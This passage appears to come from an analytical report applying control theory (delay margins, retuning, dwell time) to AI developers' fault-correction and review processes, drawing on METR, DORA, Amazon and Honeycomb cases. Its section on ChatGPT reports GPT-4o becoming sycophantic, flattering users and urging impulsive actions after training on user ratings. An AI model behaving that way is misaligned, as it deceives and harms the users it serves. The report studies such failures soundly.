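METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast any harm grows, and one can speed up without the other. A prompt that defeats a safeguard spreads as fast as people share it, even if the next model arrives in half the time. The link would be closer for a harm that AI agents spread, such as bad code they copy from one project to another, because agents that worked twice as fast could spread it twice as fast.

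Faster development might instead introduce new faults more often. In the linear equation, more frequent faults raise the average size of the error but don't change the critical delay, which depends only on a and k.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that software can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Despite the faster improvement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

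### Loops that a shorter delay can destabilise

Some loops lose stability when the delay gets shorter. Mirkin allows for this when he defines the delay margin, which he says "might also be negative". One loop in his lecture is stable with no delay, unstable with a delay of 1, stable again at 5 and unstable at 11, so cutting the delay from 5 to 1 would destabilise it.

Another of his examples makes it possible to work out why. Its transfer function is

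L(s) = 0.1·(1 − 2s) / (s(s + 1)(s² + 0.13s + 1)).

The last factor in the denominator describes an oscillation that has a period of about 6.3 seconds and fades slowly. The loop has three crossover frequencies, at about 0.103, 0.943 and 1.037 radians per second, and the last two are close to the frequency of that oscillation. Calculating the delay at which each crossover brings the loop to the edge of stability gives the following ranges.

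| Delay | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.7 s | Stable |
| 3.7 to 5.5 s | Unstable |
| 5.5 to 9.8 s | Stable |
| Just above 9.8 s | Unstable |

A delay of one full cycle has almost no effect on the timing of a wave at the ringing frequency, because the correction for one peak arrives at the next peak. This is why the loop becomes stable again at a delay of around six seconds. Cutting the delay from 6 seconds to 4 would make this loop unstable, but cutting it to 3 would not.

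In other systems, the delay provides all the damping. Consider

x''(t) + x(t) = k·x(t − τ),

with a small positive k. Without the right-hand side, x swings forever with a period of 2π, like a pendulum without friction. For a swing of this period, the delayed value x(t − τ) is equal to x(t)·cos τ − x'(t)·sin τ. The first part slightly changes the frequency. The second opposes the velocity, as friction would, as long as sin τ is positive. The swings therefore shrink at a rate of about (k/2)·sin τ for delays up to roughly half a period.

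With k at 0.1 and a natural cycle of four weeks, a one-week delay reduces the swings by about 27 per cent per cycle, while a one-day delay reduces them by only 7 per cent. With no delay, the swings never die out. Similarly, engineers sometimes add delays on purpose, because comparing a current measurement with an older one shows how fast something is changing.

### Does any review process behave like this?

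A review process would need some unusual features to work this way. The fault would have to rise and fall in a regular cycle even if nobody corrected it. In the last equation, reviewers would also have to push in the direction of the old error, the reverse of a normal correction.

The pattern reverses with normal corrections, which oppose the error. Delays of up to half a cycle make the swings grow, and delays between half a cycle and a full cycle shrink them. This is the more plausible exception for human review. Suppose scammers adopt a technique while it works and abandon it once enough platforms recognize it, so that misuse of an AI model rises and falls every eight weeks. A developer with a six-week delay might be damping this cycle by accident, and cutting the delay to two weeks would then amplify it.

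Even here, the swings grow only if the cycle has very little damping of its own. If that damping adds a term c·x' to the equation, the swings grow only when k·sin τ is larger than c. Cutting the delay further would remove most of the problem, because a one-day delay in an eight-week cycle has only about a ninth of the amplifying effect of a two-week delay.

The three Claude bugs show no sign of such a cycle. Each lasted until engineers fixed it or rolled back a change. Weekly or seasonal changes in usage wouldn't qualify as one either, because they are external inputs, which don't change the stability limit of a linear loop. To claim the exception, a developer would need evidence that a fault keeps oscillating when the correction is held constant, and that the total delay is a large fraction of the cycle.

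## Do teams spend the time they save on moving faster?

Faster review lets a team correct more strongly, but a team that corrects as strongly as the faster review allows can lose more delay margin than it gained.

### Halving the delay, then doubling the gain

In the invented example from the previous section, faster review cut the delay from 10 hours to 5 and raised the delay margin from 5.7 hours to 10.7. Suppose the team sees how little the loop now overshoots and doubles the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 per hour. The critical delay drops from 15.7 hours to 7.85, and the margin drops to 2.85 hours, half of what it was before review got faster.

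Changing the gain after the delay changes is called retuning. Engineers do it routinely, and common tuning rules set the gain in inverse proportion to the delay, as this team has done.

| | At the start | Faster review | Faster review, doubled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10 h | 5 h | 5 h |
| Gain per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| k·τ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Delay margin | 5.7 h | 10.7 h | 2.85 h |
| Time for an error of 100 to first reach zero | 10 h | 13.7 h | 5 h |
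| Overshoot | −50 | −4 | −50 |
| Standing error if new faults add 1 unit an hour | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The team has good reasons to want the higher gain. The error first reaches zero in 5 hours instead of 13.7, although it then overshoots much further. The last row of the table may matter more in practice. If new faults push the error up by d units an hour, a stable loop settles at x = d/k, where the corrections cancel that push. Doubling the gain therefore halves the error users see day to day.

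The loss is hard to see while everything runs on schedule. Since k·τ is 1 both at the start and after retuning, the retuned loop behaves like the original at twice the speed. It overshoots by the same amount, and its swings shrink by the same fraction per cycle. Even the phase margin (about 33 degrees) and the gain margin (a factor of 1.57) are unchanged, as with Mirkin's pair of loops. A team that judged its loop by any of these measures would miss the loss.

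If the reviewers were unexpectedly away and every case waited five hours longer, the original loop would have a delay of 15 hours and a k·τ of 1.5, just below the limit of 1.57. With faster review and the old gain, k·τ would be 1, well below the limit. In the retuned loop it would be 2, and the swings would double about every 40 hours for as long as the backlog kept the delay at ten hours. The loop would soon settle again if the reviewers caught up the same evening, but a backlog that lasted a week would be much more serious.

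The smaller margin matters mainly when a disruption adds a fixed amount of time. The margin is 57 per cent of the delay both at the start and after retuning, so either loop can cope with reviews that take 30 per cent longer than usual. But a power cut or a reviewer's illness lasts just as long when the team is faster, so it uses up a larger share of the smaller margin.

The shorter delay added 5 hours to the margin, and the higher gain then removed 7.85. The team could have left the gain alone or raised it less. Raising it to about 0.147 would have kept the original margin of 5.7 hours and still reduced the standing error by about a third.

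### The law of stretched systems

We can't tell from the equation whether teams really behave like this, because that depends on how organisations work. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together, are pessimistic in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006). Their "law of stretched systems" holds that every system operates at the limit of its capacity, and that people use any improvement to work more intensely and faster. On this view, a developer that halves its review latency will soon have twice as much to review.

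Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, gives its staff an unacceptable workload, or has accidents. Managers push it away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overwork by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards accidents.

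This can happen without anyone deciding to be reckless. Rasmussen discussed the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for things such as the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each made decisions that seemed reasonable within their own area. Similarly, doubling the gain in the retuning example brings an immediate benefit and no visible harm, and the team doesn't notice the lost delay margin until the reviewers are away.

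These accounts are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from case studies. Accident investigators see organisations that drifted too far, and they have less reason to study those that kept their margins. The law of stretched systems also doesn't specify a rate or time limit, so a team that has kept its spare time for a year doesn't clearly refute it.

Some broader evidence suggests that AI tools make work denser. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, while their time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9 per cent. This fits the idea that people fill the time they save, but it doesn't show that their work became less safe.

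Sometimes a company sets out to use the saved time to move faster. The engineering team at Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, aimed to double its productivity in a year. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the number of code changes it merged on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74. By June 2026, at least 82.6 per cent of its new code was attributed to AI. Incidents increased roughly in line with the number of changes, so the team had more of them to deal with, even though the average change was about as risky as before.

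A team also has a reason to raise the gain when faults become more frequent. If faults arrive 2.5 times as often in the loop above, the team has to multiply the original gain by 2.5, to 0.25 per hour, to keep the standing error d/k the same. The critical delay is then 6.3 hours, which leaves a margin of only 1.3 hours even with the faster five-hour review. The team could avoid this by preventing more faults or by accepting a larger standing error.

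A company can also use the time it saves to employ fewer reviewers. The gain and the usual delay may then stay the same, but each absence removes a larger share of the team's capacity. If reviewers are equally busy and one is ill, a team of ten loses a tenth of its capacity and a team of two loses half.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known figures on software speed and stability come from DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. DORA surveyed software professionals every year from 2014 to 2025. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative research.

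DORA uses "stability" mainly to mean how often releases go wrong, which is different from stability in control theory. One of its measures is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a problem engineers have to fix or roll back. "Throughput" is how quickly and how often a team releases changes. A team could have a high change failure rate and a stable correction loop, because the failure rate affects how fast faults arrive (d), not how the loop responds to them.

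In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability, according to a summary by the software company Encore. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wrote in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) that AI improves throughput, "but often at the cost of stability".

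Harvey's explanation is close to the law of stretched systems. He told TechTarget, a technology news publisher, that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". In its announcement, Google Cloud says more specifically that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses in the later steps. A larger volume of changes leads to instability if a team lacks strong automated tests, good version control (a record of changes that lets engineers go back to earlier code) and fast feedback. The need for fast feedback is a point in favour of faster review.

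The surveys can't show that AI caused the failures. A company under heavy competitive pressure might tell its engineers both to use AI and to spend less time on testing, and its releases would then fail more often even if the AI-written code were excellent. The surveys also rely on self-reports. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) points out that asking developers how much AI has helped them measures their perceptions. Those perceptions can differ a lot from what a company's systems record.

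The larger problem is that the surveys relate outcomes to AI use, not to review latency. AI tools mainly made writing code faster, which can shorten the time to a fix but also gives reviewers more to read. A team that reviewed the same amount of code faster might have quite different results.

DORA announced around the start of September that it would skip its annual survey and report for 2026, so there will be no survey this year to settle these questions. Circei, whose company sells software for measuring engineering teams, thinks the decision is defensible because AI tools now change faster than a yearly survey can follow.

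DORA published a report in 2026 on the financial return from AI. In its model, the change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a company adopts AI, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). At those rates, a team that also went from 100 to 200 releases a month would go from 5 failures a month to 12.

The same post quotes two much larger figures: a 242 per cent rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and a nearly 60 per cent rise in monthly incidents. If both described the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by about half, which would contradict the post's account of teams getting more done. The figures deserve little weight unless they come from different groups of teams.

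### Can releases be both faster and safer?

Many software engineers would deny that moving faster has to reduce stability. Earlier DORA research, collected in Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim's book *Accelerate* (2018), found that the teams that released most often also tended to do well on stability. The usual explanation is that they release small changes that are easy to undo. A small release contains fewer possible causes of a fault, so engineers can diagnose the fault sooner. Faster diagnosis and quick rollback both shorten the delay without requiring a higher gain.

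DORA's 2025 findings also support this. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a summary of the report, Sev (2026) notes that AI makes it tempting to produce huge blocks of code at once, and that small batches, frequent commits (saved changes) and reliable rollbacks protect against the resulting instability.

One engineer's account, *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026), describes a team whose releases got bigger instead. Once AI agents did much of the work, the average release grew from about 2 changes to about 10, and the share of releases that the team had to roll back rose from about 8 per cent to about 17 per cent. One bad change meant rolling back all the others in the same release. Automatic health checks caught each failure early, but the team still had to spend time investigating it.

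A rough calculation suggests that individual changes got safer. If changes fail independently and one bad change rolls back the whole release, an 8 per cent rollback rate with two changes per release means that about 4 per cent of changes were bad. With ten changes per release, the same share of bad changes would have produced a rollback rate of about 34 per cent. The actual rate of 17 per cent implies that fewer than 2 per cent of changes were bad. If the team had kept to two changes per release, with that share of bad changes, it would have rolled back fewer than 4 per cent of its releases.

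This supports the engineer's conclusion that the cost was "in the chunks, not the changes", but it is one team's record, and changes to the same program may not fail independently. The engineer also concluded that review needs to outpace AI, not just keep up with it. That is an argument for spare review capacity, which the law of stretched systems predicts a team will find hard to keep.

The evidence on faster releases is more mixed for the Firefox web browser. In 2011, Mozilla went from releasing major versions of Firefox that could be more than a year apart to releasing a new version every six weeks. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), Foutse Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch. Under the six-week schedule, users didn't encounter significantly more bugs after a release and developers fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner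 after users started it.

Firefox is therefore a counterexample to the claim that faster releases always let more bugs through, but the earlier crashes make it hard to call the switch a clear improvement. The study compares one product before and after the switch, so other changes at Mozilla around the same time could have affected the results. Releasing every six weeks is also very different from merging 70 changes a day.

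Newer data from automated tests are somewhat encouraging. CircleCI, which runs such tests for software teams, analysed more than 22 million test runs and similar workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate on teams' main branches (the shared version of their code) had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Oversized changes and broken builds had been common problems at the start of the year.

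Most of those teams weren't delivering any faster, though. The number of workflows active on a typical day on feature branches, which hold changes that developers haven't yet merged, had grown by 40 per cent since the first quarter. So the time that AI saved seems to have gone partly into starting more work, which then had to wait for people to review and integrate it. This outcome is milder than the one in the retuning example because unfinished code can't harm users, but it does leave reviewers with a longer queue.

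A company can also put some of the time it saves into better controls. When AI more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify merged each month, the company reviewed its safeguards and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify's response suggests that a team can notice the risk of moving faster and act on it, though the law of stretched systems may still describe a common temptation.

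### Amazon and "controlled friction"

Amazon may have lengthened its reviews after a series of failures, although it disputes important parts of this account. In March 2026 its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one that lasted about six hours, customers couldn't check out or see prices.

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's shop. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. An internal document had also listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg adds that someone deleted that reference before the meeting, and that Treadwell planned to add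 "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, as CNBC reported.

*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied there was a new sign-off rule. In its own statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

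A later report by NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, cited Business Insider and described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems. During the reset, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Amazon's denial was about new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The denial and the report could both be accurate if the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

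The case is reasonable evidence that a large company will give up some speed after failures, but weak evidence that AI had made Amazon too fast. If Amazon's account is right, the main problem was that a single mistake could do too much damage. The pressure for speed also seems to have continued after the reset. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that a team in Amazon's cloud division had taken a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Amazon had also revised its engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

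Extra reviews before release can keep some faults from reaching users, but they can also slow repairs, because a fix is a code change that needs review too. Suppose a two-review rule added four hours to every correction in the retuned loop. The delay would rise from 5 hours to 9, past the critical delay of 7.85 hours, and the loop would become unstable unless engineers could roll back a faulty release without waiting for approval.

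## Can reviewing more often cause overcorrection?

Reviewing more often can cause overcorrection if a team keeps making corrections of the same size and its data don't arrive any sooner. The review interval is separate from the delay before a change shows up in the data. If a team starts meeting daily instead of every four days, but the delay is still four days, it will make several more corrections before it sees what the first one did.

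### Half the error, every day

Suppose that at each review a team removes a fraction k of the error it sees, using data from d reviews ago. If x(n) is the error at review number n, then

x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n−d).

This is the shower equation in discrete time, where k is the gain per review instead of per second. The loop is stable only if k lies between 0 and 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*.

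At the limit, the corrections sustain a wave that neither grows nor shrinks. If the wave advances by an angle ω between reviews, the change from one review to the next is also a wave, 2·sin(ω/2) times as high. The corrections can produce a change of that size only if k equals 2·sin(ω/2). They must also arrive at the right point in the cycle, which happens when ω is π/(2d+1). Substituting this value of ω gives the limit, k = 2·sin(π/(4d+2)).

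Here are the limits for a team whose data are always four days old.

| Review interval | d | Largest stable k per review | The same limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 days | 2 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 1 day | 4 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 12 hours | 8 | 0.185 | 0.369 |

A team that removes half the visible error at each review is therefore stable if it reviews every four days and unstable if it reviews daily. The next table uses invented numbers and starts with an error that has been 100 for some time.

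| Day | Every 4 days, removing half | Daily, removing half | Daily, removing an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | −100 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | −150 | 9 |
| 12 | −25 | 150 | −7 |
| 16 | −25 | 256 | −8 |
| 20 | −13 | −213 | −4 |
| 24 | 0 | −431 | −1 |

The daily team removes 50 at its first review. The next day its data still show an error of 100, so it removes another 50, which would have been enough. But the data don't show any improvement for three more reviews, and the team removes 50 at each of them, so by day 5 the error is −150. The error then swings to −175, +288 and −466.

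The last column shows that daily review isn't the problem in itself. Removing an eighth of the visible error each day corrects at roughly the same rate as removing half every four days, and it overshoots less, to −9 instead of −25. Frequent review also allows more correction in total. A team could safely remove 30 per cent of the visible error every day, but removing 120 per cent every four days, the same total, would make the loop unstable.

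A team risks overcorrecting if it changes only its meeting schedule. Going from one review every four days to one a day then quadruples the gain per day, which is a kind of retuning that nobody decided to do.

A team can also keep a log of its recent corrections and subtract the expected effects of those that its data don't yet show from the error it measures. In the model, the team can then remove half the remaining error each day without overcorrecting, and the error falls from 100 to 50 to 25. This requires knowing in advance how much effect each correction will have. A developer may know that for a filter setting it has adjusted many times, but probably not for a round of retraining.

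### The car dealer who reacted faster

An example in Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2008) seems to show that acting sooner makes a system less stable. A car dealer wants to keep enough cars in stock to cover ten days of sales. She responds to average sales over the past five days, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. When sales rise by 10 per cent and stay there, her stock swings above and below its new target.

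The dealer decides to react faster. Averaging sales over two days instead of five makes little difference, and if anything the swings get slightly worse. Making up half the shortfall with each order instead of a third makes them much worse. When she makes up only a sixth, the swings mostly disappear.

Meadows calls the number of days over which the dealer makes up the shortfall a "response delay", and concludes that the dealer was reacting too quickly. In this report's terms, the dealer changed her gain. Her orders took as long as before to arrive, but each was larger for a given shortfall. With daily orders, the formula above gives a limit on the gain of 0.35 for a lag of four days and 0.28 for five. A gain of a third is near that limit, a half is well above it and a sixth is safely below it.

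The averaging period matters so little because it is outside the feedback loop that oscillates. Customers buy cars whether or not the dealer has ordered more, so averaging sales affects how soon she raises her target, not how soon she sees the results of her orders. Similarly, a developer could speed up its reports on how many people use a model without correcting the model's faults any sooner. The dealer most needs to shorten the factory's delay, which she can't control.

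Faster information can harm a supply chain. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) models retailers who order extra stock when they see deliveries slowing down. The extra orders slow deliveries further, so the retailers order still more. In the model, telling retailers about the delays in real time made the system highly unstable, while telling them late gave the supplier time to increase production.

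This doesn't contradict the case for faster review, because the retailers' loop makes the original problem worse instead of correcting it. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if engineers who saw a long review queue submitted changes early, or in several versions, to secure a place. Publishing the queue's length every minute might then make the queue longer, though reviewing cases faster would still shorten it.

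### Correcting what was only chance

More frequent review also gives a team more chances to react to random variation. The American quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming called such reactions "tampering" and demonstrated the problem with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, aiming for them to stop as close as possible to a target. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still.

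Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes the four rules Deming compared for aiming a funnel that drops marbles onto a target. The best rule for a process that is already stable is to aim the funnel at the target and leave it alone. Under the second rule, which sounds more careful, if a marble lands three centimetres to the right of the target, the funnel is moved three centimetres to the left of where it was.

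The second rule doubles the variance, which measures how widely the marbles scatter. Let e(n) be the random part of drop n. After each drop, the rule moves the funnel to −e(n), so the next marble lands at e(n+1) − e(n). The two random parts are independent, so their variances add, and the typical distance from the target rises by about 41 per cent.

Smaller corrections add less variance. If the operator corrects a fraction k of each miss, the variance is 2/(2 − k) times what it would be without corrections. The increase is a third when k is a half and 7 per cent when k is an eighth.

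Deming's other two rules give worse results. One measures each adjustment from the target instead of from the funnel's last position, and Reshef writes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the system "explodes". The other puts the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, so the marbles wander further and further from the target. An AI developer would follow this last rule if it judged each new model only by whether it behaved like the previous one. Each small change would look acceptable, but nothing would bring the models back to the original standard.

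In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, Shraim ran a version of the experiment with student volunteers and a catapult. The shots varied most when the students made whatever adjustments they thought necessary to hit a target 80 inches away. They varied much less after the students stopped the catapult from moving during launch and agreed on one way of holding and releasing it. These changes improved the process instead of responding to individual shots.

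Suppose 5 per cent of an AI model's answers are bad and this rate never changes. Reviewers who check 100 answers a day will find five bad ones on average, but finding three one day and eight the next would be normal. If they loosen a safety filter after the three and tighten it after the eight, they are reacting to chance, which is the same mistake as moving the funnel.

If the same reviewers split their work into four reviews a day, each review covers 25 answers, and the typical random error in their estimate doubles from about 2.2 percentage points to 4.4. Pooling four days of answers would reduce it to 1.1. A team that reviews more often without checking more answers therefore makes more frequent corrections based on less reliable estimates, unless it combines the results of several reviews.

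Deming's lesson applies only when the deviations are random. If the funnel itself is slowly slipping to the right, leaving it alone is the worst thing to do. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that purely random deviations are uncommon in industries that run continuous processes, such as chemical production, where active correction has worked very well for decades. Deviations there often persist, so today's error helps predict tomorrow's.

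A software fault usually persists too. Shraim describes two opposite mistakes that the statistician Walter Shewhart identified: treating ordinary variation as a special problem, and treating a special problem as ordinary variation. Anthropic began investigating its routing bug only after about three weeks, partly because it made the second mistake.

### Switching between two safe settings

The corrections discussed so far vary in size, but reviewers also make all-or-nothing changes, such as replacing one policy with another. Switching frequently can do harm even if both policies work well.

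Suppose a developer has a strict and a lenient policy for a model, and tracks two errors, harmful answers and needless refusals. Each week, either policy halves both errors. But the strict policy also adds one needless refusal for every harmful answer counted at the start of the week, and the lenient policy adds one harmful answer for every needless refusal counted then. These rules are invented to show the mechanism.

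If the developer starts with 100 harmful answers and no refusals and keeps the strict policy, refusals rise to 100 for two weeks and then decline. After four weeks there are about 6 harmful answers and 50 refusals, and both numbers keep falling. The lenient policy is stable in the same way.

| Week | Policy that week | Harmful answers at the end | Refusals at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict | 50 | 100 |
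| 2 | Lenient | 125 | 50 |
| 3 | Strict | 63 | 150 |
| 4 | Lenient | 181 | 75 |

Changing policy every week makes both errors grow without limit. Each policy creates a new problem at first and corrects it only later, but the developer changes policy before then. With two weeks between changes the errors still grow, but slowly, and with three weeks they shrink.

The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse (1999) proved that switching among a suitably bounded family of stable linear systems keeps the whole system stable if the average time between switches is long enough, even if a few switches come in quick succession. The number of switches in a period of length T must be no more than N₀ + T/τ_D, where τ_D is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for occasional bursts. A developer could therefore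 respond to an emergency with two quick changes, provided that it made fewer changes afterwards.

Hespanha and Morse also warn against enforcing a fixed dwell time everywhere. In a nonlinear system, keeping a bad controller for the full period may let the error grow to infinity before the period ends. Their alternative is hysteresis, switching only when another controller looks better by a set margin. A developer following this rule would change policy only when the evidence for the alternative is clearly stronger.

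### AI agents that switch their own controllers

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) combines switching with delay. The paper considers an AI agent that runs a physical system, such as a vehicle or a robot, and can change how it does so during operation. It describes five levels of agency, from an agent that follows a fixed rule to one that can rewrite its own goals and redesign its controller.

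Their main theorem gives a condition that guarantees stability:

γ > L_θ·ρ + L_d·η + β·τ + ln(ν_σ)/τ_σ + ln(ν_c)/τ_c.

The γ on the left is how fast the error fades when the agent changes nothing, and each term on the right offsets part of that rate. The first two terms account for how fast the agent adjusts its settings (ρ) and its goals (η), each multiplied by how sensitive the system is to that adjustment. The third accounts for the longest total delay, τ. The last two account for switching controllers and rearranging the system's parts. In each of these, ν is the largest factor by which one change can multiply the measure of error, and the τ in the denominator is the average time between changes.

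Eslami and Yu call this a "stability budget". If only delay and controller switching reduce stability, the average time between switches must be longer than ln(ν)/(γ − β·τ). For example, suppose γ is 0.2 per day, each switch at most doubles the error (ν = 2), and each day of delay subtracts 0.02 from γ (β = 0.02). The agent must then average at least 6.9 days between switches if the delay is five days, but only 3.9 days if the delay is one day.

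Shorter delays therefore help here too, and they allow the agent to switch more often. If it switches every four days and the delay then returns to five days, the condition no longer holds. The agent has used up its margin, much as the team did when it doubled its gain after review got faster.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Each configuration has to be stable by itself, with a known minimum rate at which its errors fade, and every kind of change needs a known limit on its speed and effect. The theorem also assumes the delay penalty, β·τ, rather than deriving it. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that breaks it may still be stable. Vu and Morgansen had already combined delay and switching in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, which proved stability for linear systems with short enough delays and slow enough switching.

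The simulations provide only modest support. In one, the theory predicts that switching is safe if the switches are at least 1.30 seconds apart on average. The text puts the observed boundary near 1.2 seconds, but the chart's caption gives 1.35, which would mean the guarantee narrowly failed. The paper's unstable run changes the adaptation, the switching and the delay together, so we can't separate their effects.

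Another simulation uses a rule from a small language model, which proposed switching controllers whenever a variable crossed 0.55. Eslami and Yu report rapid switching and instability. But under the equations they print, the variable falls below 0.55 only once from the stated starting point, and the system then settles.

In a third example, the agent alternates between a simple controller and one with extra estimating software. Errors grow much more when it switches every eight steps than when it switches every step. Slower switching is worse here because the agent stays on the troublesome controller for longer at a time.

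The analysis does not closely describe a company with human reviewers. Nobody has measured γ, β or ν for such a company, and the analysis sets the ambiguity of language to zero, although reviewers work mainly with words. But if separate agents control the delay, the adjustments and the switching, none of them can check the budget alone. The same would be true of separate safety, product and infrastructure teams that all changed one model.

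### Did ChatGPT's personality oscillate?

The changes in ChatGPT's personality in 2025 look at first like overcorrection. In April, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August it released GPT-5, and users complained that the new model was cold.

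The correction in April was quick. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored the results for two days. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

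The fault came partly from a feedback loop in training. The update had added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

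This differs from chasing noise because the ratings were biased. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and collecting more ratings would have made the measurement more precise without removing that bias. OpenAI also had better evidence before the release. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it.

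The complaints about GPT-5 went the other way. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that many users found its answers shorter and less engaging. Nick Turley, an OpenAI vice president, described the original GPT-5 as "just very to the point", according to Dataconomy (2025). On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer because it had "felt too formal", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, 2025). In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a successor that was "warmer by default".

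This would be an oscillation in the control-theory sense only if the correction for sycophancy caused the coldness. The rollback can't have caused it, because it restored an earlier version that OpenAI considered more balanced. The timing doesn't fit either. In the one-variable equation, a cycle at the edge of stability lasts four times the delay, so a delay of four or five days would produce a cycle of less than three weeks. The change from too warm to too cold took about three and a half months. If that were half a cycle, the delay would be seven or eight weeks.

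A delay of that length would be plausible for a slower loop, in which complaints about one model affect how the company trains the next. After the April release, OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy and add tests for it before each launch. Those changes could have made GPT-5 more reserved than intended. But OpenAI doesn't make that connection in its accounts, and GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The next two updates both made the model warmer, so there has been at most one reversal, which isn't enough to establish a cycle.

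These seem to have been two separate mistakes that may be linked, though the link is unproven. OpenAI misjudged a biased signal in April and misjudged how much warmth its users wanted in August. Reviewing too often doesn't explain either mistake. A strict dwell time would have made the April mistake worse by keeping the sycophantic model in use longer.

Disagreement among users can also look like oscillation from outside. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that the August change met with a backlash of its own. If some users want a warm model and others want a plain one, any setting will bring complaints, and a company that responds to whichever group is louder will keep changing direction even with no delay.

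OpenAI acknowledged in April that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the real solution was to let people customise the model's style. GPT-5.1 offered more styles, including "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky". A user who finds the model too cold can change its style without making it warmer for anyone else, and the change now takes effect at once, even in ongoing conversations.

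## What is lost when each review gets less time?

Shorter reviews let more faults through, and they don't always make a team faster. If enough hurried decisions are wrong, the cases come back and the queue can end up longer than before.

### Most of the latency is waiting

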